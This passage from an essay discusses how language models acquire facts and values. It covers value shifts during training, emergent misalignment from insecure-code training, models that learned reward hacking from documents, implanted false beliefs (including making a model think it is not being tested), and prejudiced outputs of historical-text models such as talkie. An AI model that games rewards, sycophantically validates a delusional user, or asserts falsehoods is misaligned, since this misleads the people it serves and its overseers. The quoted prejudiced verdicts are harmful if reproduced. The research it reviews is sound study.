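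The model could have learned Catholic refusals from its pretraining text. 1a3orn therefore invented a religion, Gramenism, whose followers worship a god of grass and condemn growing or eating a single crop. After training on 12,000 questions and answers, the model refused about 60 percent of the requests that violated Gramenist teaching. In one failure, it gave a user a recipe for single-grain bread and explained that the bread honoured the sacred unity of one grain. The model had misunderstood the doctrine, so it needed better information about Gramenism rather than more pressure to refuse.

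These are preliminary results from small models, and 1a3orn used another model to judge the refusals. They show that training on attitudes can affect conduct, though refusing a request is a simple kind of conduct. Ranking applicants requires weighing considerations against each other, and attitudes might affect that less reliably.

### Values that shift during ordinary training

Developers can also change a model's values without intending to. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracks the values of a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo-3, a model whose training data and intermediate stages are public. The researchers asked it 43,960 questions, each inviting it to favour one of two values. Another model scored the answers, and the researchers used the scores to rank 265 values, including trauma responsiveness and luxury, at each stage of training.

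Safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and fell during preference training, in which it learns to favour one of two answers. Reinforcement learning changed them little, perhaps because it used only tasks with checkable solutions. After preference training, the model had also learned to validate the beliefs of a user who appeared to be psychotic.

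Training a model to prefer the better of two answers may not prevent such shifts. In one run, the researchers trained a version of Olmo on pairs in which the preferred answer was the safer one. The model still became less safe, because even the preferred answers were much less safe than what it would have written itself. If a developer's best letters about admitting women are worse than those the model would write, training on them could lower the weight the model gives to women's interests.

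A model's willingness to refuse requests complicates these findings. For many of the safety-related values, a refusal counted as the most favourable answer, so a model that refused less would seem to hold those values less strongly. The researchers wrote a second set of questions that avoided refusals, and safety-related values still tended to move together, though less so. They also tried to predict the shifts from the training data, and their predictions were generally better than chance. They call these results somewhat inconclusive, however, because a general change in willingness to refuse might explain much of the success.

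### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior far outside that task, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the original example in 2025, in which training models on insecure code gave them a broadly "evil" character, while training on secure code did not. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one model from the Qwen family.

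According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the broad misconduct largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the flaws alone were not enough to produce it. If the models had merely learned bad programming, the purpose of the code should have made little difference. They seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give a user unsafe code without warning.

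Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: training may strengthen a malicious character already latent in the model, the model may respond to the intent implied by the data, or the training process itself may be the cause. There is direct experimental evidence for a latent character. In the work on a pre-existing persona, researchers found a pattern of internal activity common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training. Suppressing the pattern during training reduced broad misconduct from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to a model with no harmful training raised misconduct to as much as 45.4 percent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well it would behave on particular questions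 afterwards.

Intent may still play a role if the model has a latent character, since flawed code that looks malicious may bring that character out. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises explanations of this kind for relying on subjective choices about which internal features to manipulate. Whatever the cause, a developer who corrects one attitude should check the others. Letters that teach the discounting model to respect female applicants might make it more considerate in general, but carelessly written letters could teach it something worse.

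### The cost of the wrong remedy

Giving facts to an indifferent system may only make it more capable. If the dean gives the discounting model the rules on admissions appeals, it can write rejections that are harder to overturn. Jose and Stastny saw something similar when the model learned reward hacking faster and more reliably because of their documents about it. They attribute this partly to the information about methods in the documents and partly to the documents' favourable tone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the facts alone contributed.

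Training a model on verdicts is a poor way to correct its ignorance. Suppose a developer trains the misinformed model on letters that recommend admitting women but never corrects its estimate of how many graduate. The model may learn to recommend admitting women to medical school but still oppose scholarships for them because it expects most to drop out. The developer would have to find and correct each of these recommendations separately, whereas teaching the model the true graduation rate could correct them all.

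Making a model assert what it does not believe may also do wider harm. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted by how wrong they were. None had harmful content. The model gave misaligned answers to about 4 percent of unrelated questions after training on mildly wrong mathematics, and to more than 60 percent after training on the most wrong answers. In all four subjects, the more strongly the original model disbelieved the answers, the worse the trained model behaved.

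Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then trained models to assert a single false fact about a recent event. In one version, the training answers came from a model instructed to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. In the other, they came from a model that had read a coherent account of a world in which that outcome really occurred. The researchers removed the instructions and the account before training. The coherent account led to less misconduct for 11 of the 12 facts, and misconduct was generally worst in models that still represented the true outcome internally. The researchers suggest that the conflict between what a model asserts and what it believes causes the misconduct, though their evidence for this is mostly correlational.

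They also point out that a true update looks false to a model if it contradicts the model's beliefs. The misinformed model would therefore treat the correct completion rates as a mistake, so a developer should check that it believes them and doesn't just repeat them. The experiments used only factual answers, so it is unclear whether recommendations have the same effect as factual assertions. For the mixed model, the developer should probably correct the facts first, so that a false belief doesn't distort the measurement of how much weight the model gives to women's interests.

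A developer could also improve a model's advice by giving it a useful false belief, but this would not correct its bad values. Suppose the discounting model falsely believes that patients of female doctors live ten years longer. It would recommend admitting women for the patients' sake but still give the women's interests a quarter of their proper weight. Once the false belief was corrected, it would return to its old advice.

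A model is quite likely to discover an implanted falsehood if it can search for information or if the falsehood is implausible. When the auditor in the moral-personhood experiment challenged the trained model about the consortium, the model repeatedly switched between admitting that it had made the consortium up and insisting that it was real. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that an intelligent model that knew about synthetic documents could detect traces of the method and infer which of its beliefs were false. Such a model might then distrust true corrections as well. Implanted falsehoods have legitimate uses, such as making a test model believe that it is not being tested, but these are ways of studying a model's conduct and do not improve its values.

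### Who decides that a value needs correcting

People who disagree about completion rates can check the school's records, but no record settles whether a fetus has the same claims as an adult or how much a pig's pain matters. The training methods do not settle these questions either. 1a3orn used the same method to instil Catholicism and a religion about grass, and endorsed neither set of moral attitudes.

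In practice, developers usually decide, because they write the principles and choose the examples. Someone has to decide, and the Olmo-3 results suggest that a developer who tries to leave values alone will change them anyway. But this gives a few companies influence over the advice that millions of people receive. Those companies also have commercial interests and, like the privileged groups Moody-Adams describes, may fail to notice a moral problem when noticing it would be expensive.

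Users could instead choose the values a model should have. A Catholic hospital might reasonably want an adviser that shares its teachings. But a dean who gives women's interests little weight could then choose a model that agrees with him, and the applicants he rejects would have no say. If legislators chose, they could claim to represent both the dean and the applicants, though laws differ between countries and a majority can be wrong.

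One compromise is to treat disputed and undisputed values differently. A developer could train a model to give women's interests full weight, on which there is now wide agreement, while leaving it more neutral about abortion. On disputed questions, the developer would still correct factual mistakes, make sure the model notices what each side thinks important, and publish the principles it used so that outsiders could object to them. In a related approach, one instruction that Kutasov and colleagues used to generate training examples was for the model to argue openly against rules it thought unjust but leave the final decision to humans. That limits the harm a model can do by acting on a mistaken value, but it does not determine which values are mistaken.

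The compromise also depends on judging which questions are open to reasonable dispute, and that judgement can be wrong. Rosen's Smith saved for his sons' education but not his daughters', and in 1952 everyone he took seriously agreed with him. A developer in Smith's society who followed the compromise might have left the discounting model as it was, or trained a fairer model to be more like it.

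## Prejudice learned from one-sided evidence

Rosen's Smith had no bad science to support his view of his daughters. Other people learn false facts and bad values together, from the same parents and books, and it can be hard to tell which of the two explains what they later do.

In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly describes Solomon, a boy in a small, isolated farming community in a poor country. Solomon believes that women are much worse than men at abstract thinking. None of the women he knows has shown any talent for it, and the people around him agree that women are not capable of it. Miranda Fricker, who took up the example in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), adds that men wrote all of the local library's books on abstract subjects. Both philosophers think that Solomon has so far made an honest mistake.

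Solomon then wins a place at a university, where he studies alongside women who are plainly good at abstract thinking. If he changes his mind, his mistake was honest, but if he doesn't, Arpaly and Fricker would call his belief a prejudice. Vinten (2025) reports in *On Prejudice* that the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed a similar test in 1954, on which a prejudgement becomes a prejudice only if new knowledge cannot reverse it. Allport's test is close to the information test for a language model, in which a dean gives the model the completion rates and sees whether its advice changes.

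Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, presents Arpaly's argument that resistance to evidence reveals something about a person's motives. A visitor newly arrived from another planet with a very bad travel guide might honestly believe that Jews are conspiring to rule the world. But many people on Earth who believe this have met Jewish people and know what such beliefs have led to, so hatred or resentment probably sustains their belief. This reasoning depends on a gap between what someone believes and what their evidence supports, which seems to be absent in Solomon's village.

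### The Solomon who never leaves home

Suppose that someone else gets the university place, and Solomon spends his whole life in the village. If prejudice requires resisting evidence, he never becomes prejudiced. But he could be a man who would have changed his mind within a week of starting at the university, or one who would have decided that the women there were cheating. In the village, both men would say the same things about women, and nobody would have reason to treat them differently.

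The second man seems to have been prejudiced even before any journey to the university. He was already disposed to dismiss women's achievements, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and the journey would only have revealed this. Some people may have no settled disposition, because their reaction would depend on who their first friends at the university turned out to be. In those cases, there may be no answer to whether the mistake was honest.

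Smaller tests are also possible in the village. If Solomon's sister solves a problem before he does, he might be curious or annoyed. Someone could also ask him whether a girl who *was* good at mathematics should study it. If he says that educating her would be a waste because she is a girl, he has another fault besides his low opinion of women's abilities. A term at the university might correct that opinion without changing his answer.

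### Whether evidence can justify a prejudice

Begby, in *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, argues that Solomon could keep his belief at the university without being irrational. Solomon thinks that women are typically less able than men at abstract thinking, but that some women are very able. He already knows that the sexes overlap, because he considers his cousin Ron as dim as most women. His belief is more like "ducks lay eggs", which people accept although male ducks don't. Arpaly and Fricker would be right if he believed that every woman is worse at abstract thinking than every man, since one brilliant woman would refute that, but few prejudices are so simple.

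On that view, he would expect to find the able women at a university. The university selected them for ability, so they are a skewed sample, and meeting them gives him little reason to change his mind about women in general. If he had thought that almost no woman could match any man, he would have to revise that belief, but he could reasonably conclude only that the gap is smaller than he had supposed. He would still hold a false and demeaning view of women, even though he had responded correctly to the evidence.

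This argument works better for the women's talent than for their numbers. Suppose ability follows a bell curve with the same spread in each sex, and the university admits everyone at least two standard deviations above the male average. If women averaged one standard deviation lower than men, about 17 men would qualify for every woman. Solomon's belief therefore predicts a few brilliant women in the lecture hall, and he should be very surprised if half the students are women. Finding one woman for every 17 men would fit his belief, but it would also fit the belief that women are just as able and rarely get the chance to apply.

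Vinten reports another objection, from M. Giulia Napolitano, who thinks prejudices resemble the claim that "sea turtles are long-lived". That claim is about what sea turtles are like by nature, and it is true even though many of them die young, whereas "American barns are red" is about how common red barns are. If Solomon believes that women are bad at abstract thinking *because* they are women, then evidence about causes also counts against his belief. At the university he will learn how institutions excluded women, and people will tell him that he is wrong. He may have had some of this evidence at home. If the village sends its boys to school and keeps its girls in the fields, he knows that, and it is an obvious alternative explanation of what he has observed.

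Begby could reply that nobody in the village has suggested this explanation, and that what people tell a child is evidence even when it is false. Cardiff University's *Prejudiced Belief* makes the related point that families and school curricula spread prejudice, and that what they teach can be very strong evidence. Begby accepts that the objection that Solomon ought to look further has some merit, but points out that most people believe used-car salesmen are dishonest and have never checked. It would be unfair to hold Solomon to a higher standard just because his stereotype happens to be false.

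Part of the dispute is about the word "prejudice". Vinten defends the ordinary definition, on which prejudice involves failing to respect the evidence, and agrees that someone could rationally hold a negative stereotype. Vinten also notes that Begby accepts in a later book that some finite number of encounters with able women would make Solomon's belief irrational. The argument still matters because a person can reason well from bad evidence to a belief that harms others, and that belief then affects how he interprets what he learns next.

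Prejudice learned from one-sided evidence complicates the information test. A misinformed model might accept that four in five of the women in the dean's records finished, but infer that they were exceptional and that their results are a poor guide to how the next applicants will do. It would then keep advising against admitting women, and the dean might wrongly conclude that it had bad values. He should ask how it expects the next hundred women to do, and whether it would draw the same inference from equally good records about men.

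### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Even if Solomon's evidence justifies his belief, women might have a complaint against him for holding it. Philosophers call this doxastic wronging, which means wronging someone by what you believe about them. Basu's main example is Spencer, a waiter who cites studies finding that black diners tip less on average than white diners and believes that the black diner at his table will tip badly. She grants for the sake of argument that his belief fits the evidence and that he bears nobody any ill will, but she thinks he still wrongs the diner.

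Treating the diner worse would obviously wrong them, but Basu thinks the belief alone wrongs them too. She imagines a security guard who believes that Jada, a customer leaving the shop, has stolen the bag she is carrying. He hates his employer, so he does nothing. Jada never finds out, but most people would not want anyone to think this of them. If Basu is right, the Solomon who never leaves home may wrong the women of his village even if he is always polite to them.

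The usual objection is that people cannot choose their beliefs, which is also why Rosen traced blame back to a failure of inquiry. Basu replies that people may have enough control over their beliefs through how they respond to evidence. She also argues that the judgement that Spencer does something wrong is more convincing than the theory that would excuse him. But she asks readers to grant at the outset that he seems to commit a wrong, so the example will not persuade someone who doubts it.

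In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre admit that beliefs can seem to wrong people. In one of their examples, you are a recovering alcoholic, a colleague spills wine on your sleeve, and your partner smells it and believes you are drinking again. They think the wrong, if there is one, lies in something closely related to the belief rather than in the belief itself. For instance, your partner may have owed you a chance to explain. They also argue that a duty to believe against the evidence would be very hard to follow knowingly. Someone would have to think, "The evidence shows that my friend behaved shamefully, but I refuse to believe it on moral grounds", which is barely coherent.

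A less demanding view, called moral encroachment, avoids this conflict by letting moral considerations affect how much evidence a belief needs. Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment*, starts from a simple rule. Evidence *E* justifies believing *p* only if

Pr(*p* | *E*) ≥ *t*,

where *t* is a threshold that can vary with the stakes. If a waiter is "pretty sure" that a dish contains no nuts, that may be enough for someone who merely dislikes them, but not for someone with a deadly allergy. On this view, the risk of wronging a person can raise *t* as well.

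Basu's main example is a club with 500 guests, of whom five are black, and 50 staff, all of whom are black. Agnes sees a well-dressed black man and believes that he works there. Going by the numbers alone, the probability that she is right is about 91 percent, since 50 of the 55 black people at the club are staff. That would be high enough to justify believing that it will rain tomorrow. Basu thinks it is not enough here, because the club's history of exclusion produced the numbers and because black people have so often faced this mistake. She says that facts may be products of racism even if they are not racist themselves, and that anyone who reasons from them should consider where they came from.

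A higher threshold does not fully explain what is wrong with Agnes's belief. If the club had only one black guest, the probability would rise to 50/51, or about 98 percent. The more thoroughly a club excludes black people, the more easily Agnes's belief passes any fixed threshold. Basu recognises that a higher probability does not remove the moral objection, but this suggests that the objection is not really about the amount of evidence.

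Enoch and Spectre also point out that a threshold for belief does not obviously apply to degrees of confidence. If your partner's confidence that you are drinking again rose from 0.1 to 0.8, you would probably be hurt in much the same way even if your partner did not outright believe it. This objection is especially serious for language models, because a model can do harm without outright belief. The misinformed model turns women away because it puts their chance of finishing at one in five, and asking it to withhold belief would not change that estimate.

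The philosopher Georgi Gardiner rejects moral encroachment for a different reason. Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020) summarises her view that the evidence, if followed carefully, does not support racist beliefs, which come from a lack of evidence or from mistakes in statistical reasoning. This may well be true of Spencer, who quickly draws a conclusion about one diner from an average. It is less convincing about Solomon, because the evidence he has is misleading.

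Basu's advice to ask where facts came from is useful whatever one thinks of thresholds, because it would lead Solomon to ask why no woman in his village does mathematics. His neighbours also don't need to show that he was irrational to object to how he treats them. Oxford University Press, in its summary of Begby's later book, says that making responsibility depend on irrationality would unreasonably burden victims of prejudice, who would have to show that the people who harmed them could have known better.

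### How facts and values become entangled

So far we have been able to describe Solomon's false belief separately from the importance he gives to women's interests, but ordinary language often combines description and evaluation. Someone who calls a student's ambition "unwomanly" is saying that women do not usually have such ambitions and condemning her for having them. Philosophers call words like this thick terms, and more familiar examples are "cruel" and "brave". They disagree about whether the description and the evaluation can be separated. R. M. Hare thought that someone could always give the description neutrally, without the judgement. John McDowell doubted this, because there may be no neutral feature that all cruel acts share, and someone who had no sense of why people object to cruelty might not know how to apply the word to a new case.

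Hare's view seems right for many insults, and the dean can make a lot of progress by rewriting his questions in plain words. But a thick term can hide a factual claim from people who would want to check it. If a report calls a student "hysterical", it tells readers that she was upset and also gives them a reason to ignore what she was upset about. Correcting the school's completion figures would not change that description.

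A language can also lack a word that someone needs. Fricker calls it hermeneutical injustice when a gap in a society's shared concepts makes it unfairly hard for someone to understand or explain her own experience, and the gap exists because people like her had little say in forming those concepts. Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she did not know how to describe what had happened, so she gave "personal reasons" for leaving. Officials turned down her claim. A group of women who met to discuss such experiences later settled on the term "sexual harassment".

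An official could have learned about each incident and still seen only unwelcome flirting and an employee who could not cope with it. He needed the concept of sexual harassment to see what the incidents had in common and why they gave Wood a good reason to leave. Lacking such a concept does not fit neatly into either factual or moral ignorance.

In "White Ignorance" (2007), Charles Mills explains why such gaps can last by describing patterns of ignorance that come from white people's dominant position and help to maintain it. His examples include textbooks that say little about colonial atrocities, courts that refused to hear black witnesses against white defendants, and the concept of the "savage", which affected how European settlers saw the people whose land they took. Mills includes moral mistakes as well as factual ones in this ignorance. He also thinks that someone can share in it without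 racial ill will, by learning from a society that others arranged to suit themselves.

A pattern of ignorance can serve a group even if most of its members never avoid an unwelcome truth, provided that the people who run schools and newspapers keep what suits them and drop the rest. This differs from motivated ignorance, in which one person avoids such a truth. Not every convenient falsehood exists because it is convenient, so anyone who gives this explanation should be able to point to a mechanism, such as the rule that kept black witnesses out of court.

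### What a model learns from a narrow corpus

Pretraining on old or one-sided text can reproduce all of this. The developer adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the quantity

*L* = −Σ log Pr(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* in the corpus. The sum has one term for each token, and it treats a token that reports an event in the same way as one that passes judgement on it. Suppose a newspaper writes that a student's unwomanly ambition ended in collapse. The model improves its score by learning to expect "unwomanly" near ambitious women, and also by learning to expect "collapse" near "unwomanly". Nothing in the procedure marks the first as an opinion and the second as a claim that someone could check.

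The writers' values also affect which facts reach the corpus. Suppose that 100 women enter medical training and 80 finish. Newspapers consider women's failures more newsworthy than their successes, so they describe 16 of the 20 who drop out and only four of the 80 who finish. Even if every report were accurate, a model that learned completion rates from these 20 cases would estimate the rate at one in five, the same as the misinformed model's estimate. More text from the same newspapers would only make the model more confident of the wrong number.

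Writers can produce one-sided evidence without intending to. Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* mentions a study in which Princeton fans who watched a film of a football game against Dartmouth reported nearly twice as many violations by the Dartmouth team as Dartmouth fans did. Journalists who disliked the idea of women doctors might similarly have noticed more of the failures. Letters from the women who qualified could have corrected the impression, but if nobody published them, they won't be in the model's training data.

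A missing concept can distort the facts further. If several women left because a professor harassed them, and they gave "personal reasons" as Wood did, the model may treat their departures as evidence that women lack stamina. It may also lack a ready way to state the objection. Wood and her allies made their new term out of two old words, and a capable model could likewise describe the pattern in a longer phrase, but it is less likely to do so unprompted because few of the texts it learned from do.

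A model's factual beliefs and values are harder to test separately if it learned them together. Suppose a model learned its low estimate of women's prospects and its low regard for their interests from the same sentences. The dean's records might shift both, or the model might accept the figures and still treat successful women as unwomanly exceptions. The dean can check by asking the model to weigh complaints about a dangerous laboratory before and after he supplies the records. If it gives women's complaints more weight afterwards, the records changed more than its estimate of women's prospects.

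### Where the analogy with Solomon fails

A model trained on such a corpus resembles the Solomon who never leaves home, and perhaps even more closely the visitor from another planet with the bad travel guide. Solomon can look around his village, where he knows his cousin Ron and can watch his sister do the accounts. But during pretraining, a model that learns only from text can compare that text only with other text.

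Solomon also has some choice about what he reads and whom he asks, so we can reasonably ask whether he should have inquired further. A model has no such choice during pretraining, so the question of negligence applies mainly to its developer. Once the model can search for information itself, its position is more like Solomon's at the university.

Solomon may also benefit from his mistake. If women are unfit for study, he faces less competition for a university place and can expect his sister to cook his dinner. A model gains nothing comparable from believing that women drop out. Later training can create a similar pressure, for instance if deans give higher ratings to letters that agree with them, but then the deans benefit from the belief rather than the model.

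A model may be slow to give up the belief even without a motive for holding it. A corpus written by people with reasons to exclude women contains their excuses as well as their conclusions. If someone shows that women finish the training, the next arguments in the old books may be that study damages their health and then that patients will not trust them. A model can learn this sequence and repeat it. The pig farmer's string of new excuses suggested that he had never given his piglets' pain much weight. The same pattern is weaker evidence about a model, because it may be repeating other people's excuses with no motive of its own.

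The dean therefore has to answer the excuses one at a time, or stipulate that they are all false, and see whether the model's advice changes. If it then recommends admitting women, it was badly misinformed, however stubborn it seemed. If it still advises against admitting them but would admit men with the same prospects, it has an objectionable value, even if the people whose interests that value served died long before anyone trained the model.

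## Models trained only on historical text

Researchers have recently trained language models, called historical-text or vintage models, only on text from before a chosen date. The training data consists of old books and newspapers, with almost nothing written after that date. Many of the writers saw no reason to let women become doctors, and the models learn both facts and values from these texts.

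A modern model can play someone from 1914 only by leaving out what it learned from later text, which a model trained only on historical text does not have to do. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A second model, trained to estimate when prose was written, tended to date the continuations to the twenty-first century, even when GPT-4o had first been given 20 examples of the period's writing. Depending on the model, up to a fifth of the answers also revealed a later viewpoint, for example by remarking that something was not yet known in 1914. If its developers kept later text out, a historical-text model cannot have read the completion rates of women who trained in the 1970s, so a dean who gives it those figures is giving it new information.

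### How researchers build them

One of the largest of these models, talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report training it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. All this text began on paper, so software had to transcribe it. In their experiments, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised the figure to 70 percent. Newer software made fewer mistakes but sometimes inserted modern facts into the transcriptions.

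Levine and his co-authors also trained a "modern twin" on text from today's web, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The project's download page, talkie-lm, offers the twin for controlled comparisons.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a smaller model, with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text published from 1700 up to a 1913 cutoff. Almost 98 percent of the tokens came from books in Harvard's library. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three much smaller Polish models, with 47, 107 and 349 million parameters, on about 3.1 billion words printed between 1800 and 1918.

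A model trained only on historical text can be ignorant of something and still write about it confidently. The Polish models only continue a text, without flagging gaps in their knowledge. When Kocur gave the largest one a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it dated the event to 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It also placed Poland's entry into the European Union in 1669.

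### What they say about moral matters

Kocur gave two of the Polish models the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase from the period that treats Jews as a problem. The 107-million-parameter model described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office, a stock figure in hostile newspapers. The 349-million-parameter model imitated a demographic report and invented its statistics. It put the number of foreign Jews in Galicia at about 700,000, then put the total number of Jews in the province at 82,000. Kocur calls the two figures irreconcilable.

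These are single samples, and the heading made such content likely. Kocur therefore also gave the largest model neutral openings, and about 12 percent of 2,577 continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of the 320 mentions and judged three prejudiced, too few to give a reliable rate. Five modern language models applied the same written criterion to a slightly earlier version of the full set, and the share they classified as prejudiced ranged from 6.3 to 39.9 percent, which gives reason to doubt that one model can reliably measure another's prejudice.

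Luo and colleagues mainly tested their model on historical events and general ability. They say it reflects one possible worldview of 1913 and may produce offensive text.

The most useful moral verdicts come from talkie. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to such a model would change people's tendency to think that earlier generations were more moral. The study randomly assigned 240 people to talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its verdicts, with its reasons, on four of twelve topics. The topics included contraception, abortion, married women's paid work and the employment of a gay teacher. Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. People also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much their predecessors of a century ago valued kindness and honesty. Their ratings fell from 5.49 to 4.66 after they talked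 to talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 after they talked to GPT-5.5.

### Sorting the reasons

Yakura and colleagues print three of talkie's verdicts with the reasons it gave. The table separates checkable claims from value judgements in these and in the two Polish continuations.

| Output | Checkable claim | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| talkie: executing a murderer is "justifiable" | None | Murder is so dreadful that no punishment is too severe |
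| talkie: spanking a child who misbehaves is "justifiable" | It keeps the child from doing worse | Unstated: this is worth the child's pain |
| talkie: marriage between people of different races is "unsuccessful" | Racial differences make a marriage less harmonious | Unstated: such a marriage is therefore a bad thing |
| Polish model, 107 million parameters | Jewish tavern-keepers spread drunkenness | They are unfit for public office |
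| Polish model, 349 million parameters | The population figures | None stated |

The reason talkie gives for the death penalty is a view about what murderers deserve, so evidence that executions do not deter murderers would not change it. Many people who know the evidence on deterrence still hold that view. Its reason for spanking depends on whether spanked children go on to behave better, which psychologists can study. If talkie still called spanking justifiable when asked to suppose that it has no effect on behaviour, the stated reason would not explain the verdict.

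The verdict on interracial marriage, which also looks factual, seems to depend on an unstated value judgment. A survey of married couples would not settle it. Some of these couples may well have been unhappy because their neighbours shunned them. Their marriages would then be less harmonious, in line with talkie's claim, but the neighbours would be the cause. Even if the claim were true as it stands, it would at most give a couple something to consider before marrying, and would not justify condemning them.

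The tavern-keeper example combines both kinds of fault. The claim about drunkenness is a generalisation that can be checked, but even if it were true of some tavern-keepers, that would not make Jews as a group unfit for office. The invented statistics contain no open insult. They are also hard to describe as a mistaken belief, because the model might well have produced different numbers on another attempt.

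Refuting the printed reason for one of talkie's verdicts may also achieve little if talkie defends the same verdict on many different grounds. Yakura and colleagues first asked it to complete a sentence with a one-word judgement, then asked for the reason in at most twelve words. They drew 25 completions for each topic. The verdicts usually leaned one way, though they were divided on spanking and euthanasia. The reasons almost never repeated, although some of that variation may only be wording. The researchers then picked one answer per topic that was coherent, easy to understand and possible for a participant to guess.

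In open conversation, many participants asked talkie about women, racial minorities and gay people, and often pointed out that it endorsed equality in general but judged particular groups unfavourably. A stipulated-facts test could help show whether false beliefs about those groups explain this.

### What gets in the way

Some text written after the cutoff dates gets into these models' training data. According to Levine and colleagues, talkie shows knowledge of some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues found that their 1913 model showed knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which they traced to journals that a library had catalogued under the year the series began. In their test of historical events, talkie and the 1913 model showed knowledge of fewer than 1 percent of the events after their cutoffs. But the conversational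 version of talkie showed knowledge of only 53 percent of the earlier events, and the best version of the 1913 model about 20 percent, so the low figures partly reflect the models' poor recall in general.

Leaked events are fairly easy to detect because they have dates, but Luo and colleagues warn that leaked social values are much harder to find. Talkie could learn a more modern view of race from a few post-war pages, and a quiz about events would not reveal it.

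Training a historical-text model to hold conversations can introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues took talkie's first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers, trained it towards the ones Claude preferred, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. An earlier, smaller version spoke in numbered lists after this process. Claude was judging how well talkie followed instructions, not its morals, but it might still have preferred answers that a modern reader finds decent. A humane answer from talkie is therefore weaker evidence about the old texts than an inhumane one. It is unclear how far this affects the verdicts in the Time Machine experiment, because Yakura and colleagues describe their version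 of talkie as instruction-tuned in one appendix and as not instruction-tuned in another.

Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by allowing an answer into the training examples only if its words came from an old source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the first thousand questions for these answers, and the historical model learned to write the rest.

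A model's size also affects what it knows and what it can infer. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions, with answers taken almost entirely from texts published between 1831 and 1930. On the questions of knowledge and inference, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 percent. So talkie lacks many facts that people knew in 1930, as well as those nobody knew yet. It may also be too weak to work out what the school's records imply.

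If talkie's modern twin makes the same mistake with a table of completion rates, limited ability is a likely explanation. But comparing the two models cannot show whether talkie's verdicts come from its facts or its values, because the models learned both different facts and different values from different kinds of writing.

A much more capable modern model playing a historical role is not a substitute either. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 at writing passages to fit a given historical setting, while talkie scored 32.9. But Underwood and colleagues find that the best modern models exaggerate whatever now seems strange about the past, giving characters too many "thees" and "thous" and making the women excessively pious. A researcher who relied on them might be studying how people today imagine Victorian prejudice.

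### Why the output is not a survey of the past

Talkie is poor evidence of what people believed a century ago, although users who talked to it understandably changed their minds about the people of that time. Yakura and colleagues describe the model as an extension of what people wrote and others preserved. Most people in 1930 published nothing, so a corpus could include millions of words from an editor who wrote every day and none from his cook, even if she disagreed with him.

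Libraries' selections also shape the training text. About four fifths of Kocur's text comes from the digital collection of the Jagiellonian Library in Kraków, and 94 percent of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals. Most of these issues appeared in Austria-Hungary, because Poland was then divided between three empires. A hostile continuation about Galicia may reflect what some newspaper editors in Kraków and Lwów chose to print, but it is much weaker evidence of what a farmer near Warsaw thought of his Jewish neighbours.

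Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's majority verdicts with the oldest opinion polls they could find. The verdicts matched the polls on five of eight topics, or five of seven if abortion is excluded because its poll asked a narrower question. No polls on these topics exist from before 1931, so the comparison uses polls from the mid-1930s to the 1960s, and opinion could have changed by then. Random guessing could easily match the polls on five of eight topics.

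Researchers can still use talkie to study ignorance and bad values in AI systems, because its dispositions are real features of the model whether or not anyone in 1930 shared them. But a fault in talkie does not show that people in 1930 had the same fault.

### Learning how moral views change

In an earlier project, *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worried that AI systems trained on today's opinions would entrench today's moral mistakes. They proposed that AI systems should learn how moral views have improved in the past, as when societies abolished slavery, so that the systems could help continue that improvement. They collected texts from 1221 to 2022 and made two models for each of nine centuries by further training versions of Llama 3, a modern model, on these texts. Even the thirteenth-century models therefore started out with modern knowledge.

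To compare values across centuries, Qiu and colleagues converted each model's answers to moral questions into 19 numbers. Write φ(*s*ₙ) for the numbers of the model that stands for people in century *n*, and φ(*a*ₙ) for those of the AI system under test. In the simplest challenge, the system's score is

*U* = Σ similarity(φ(*s*ₙ), φ(*a*ₙ)),

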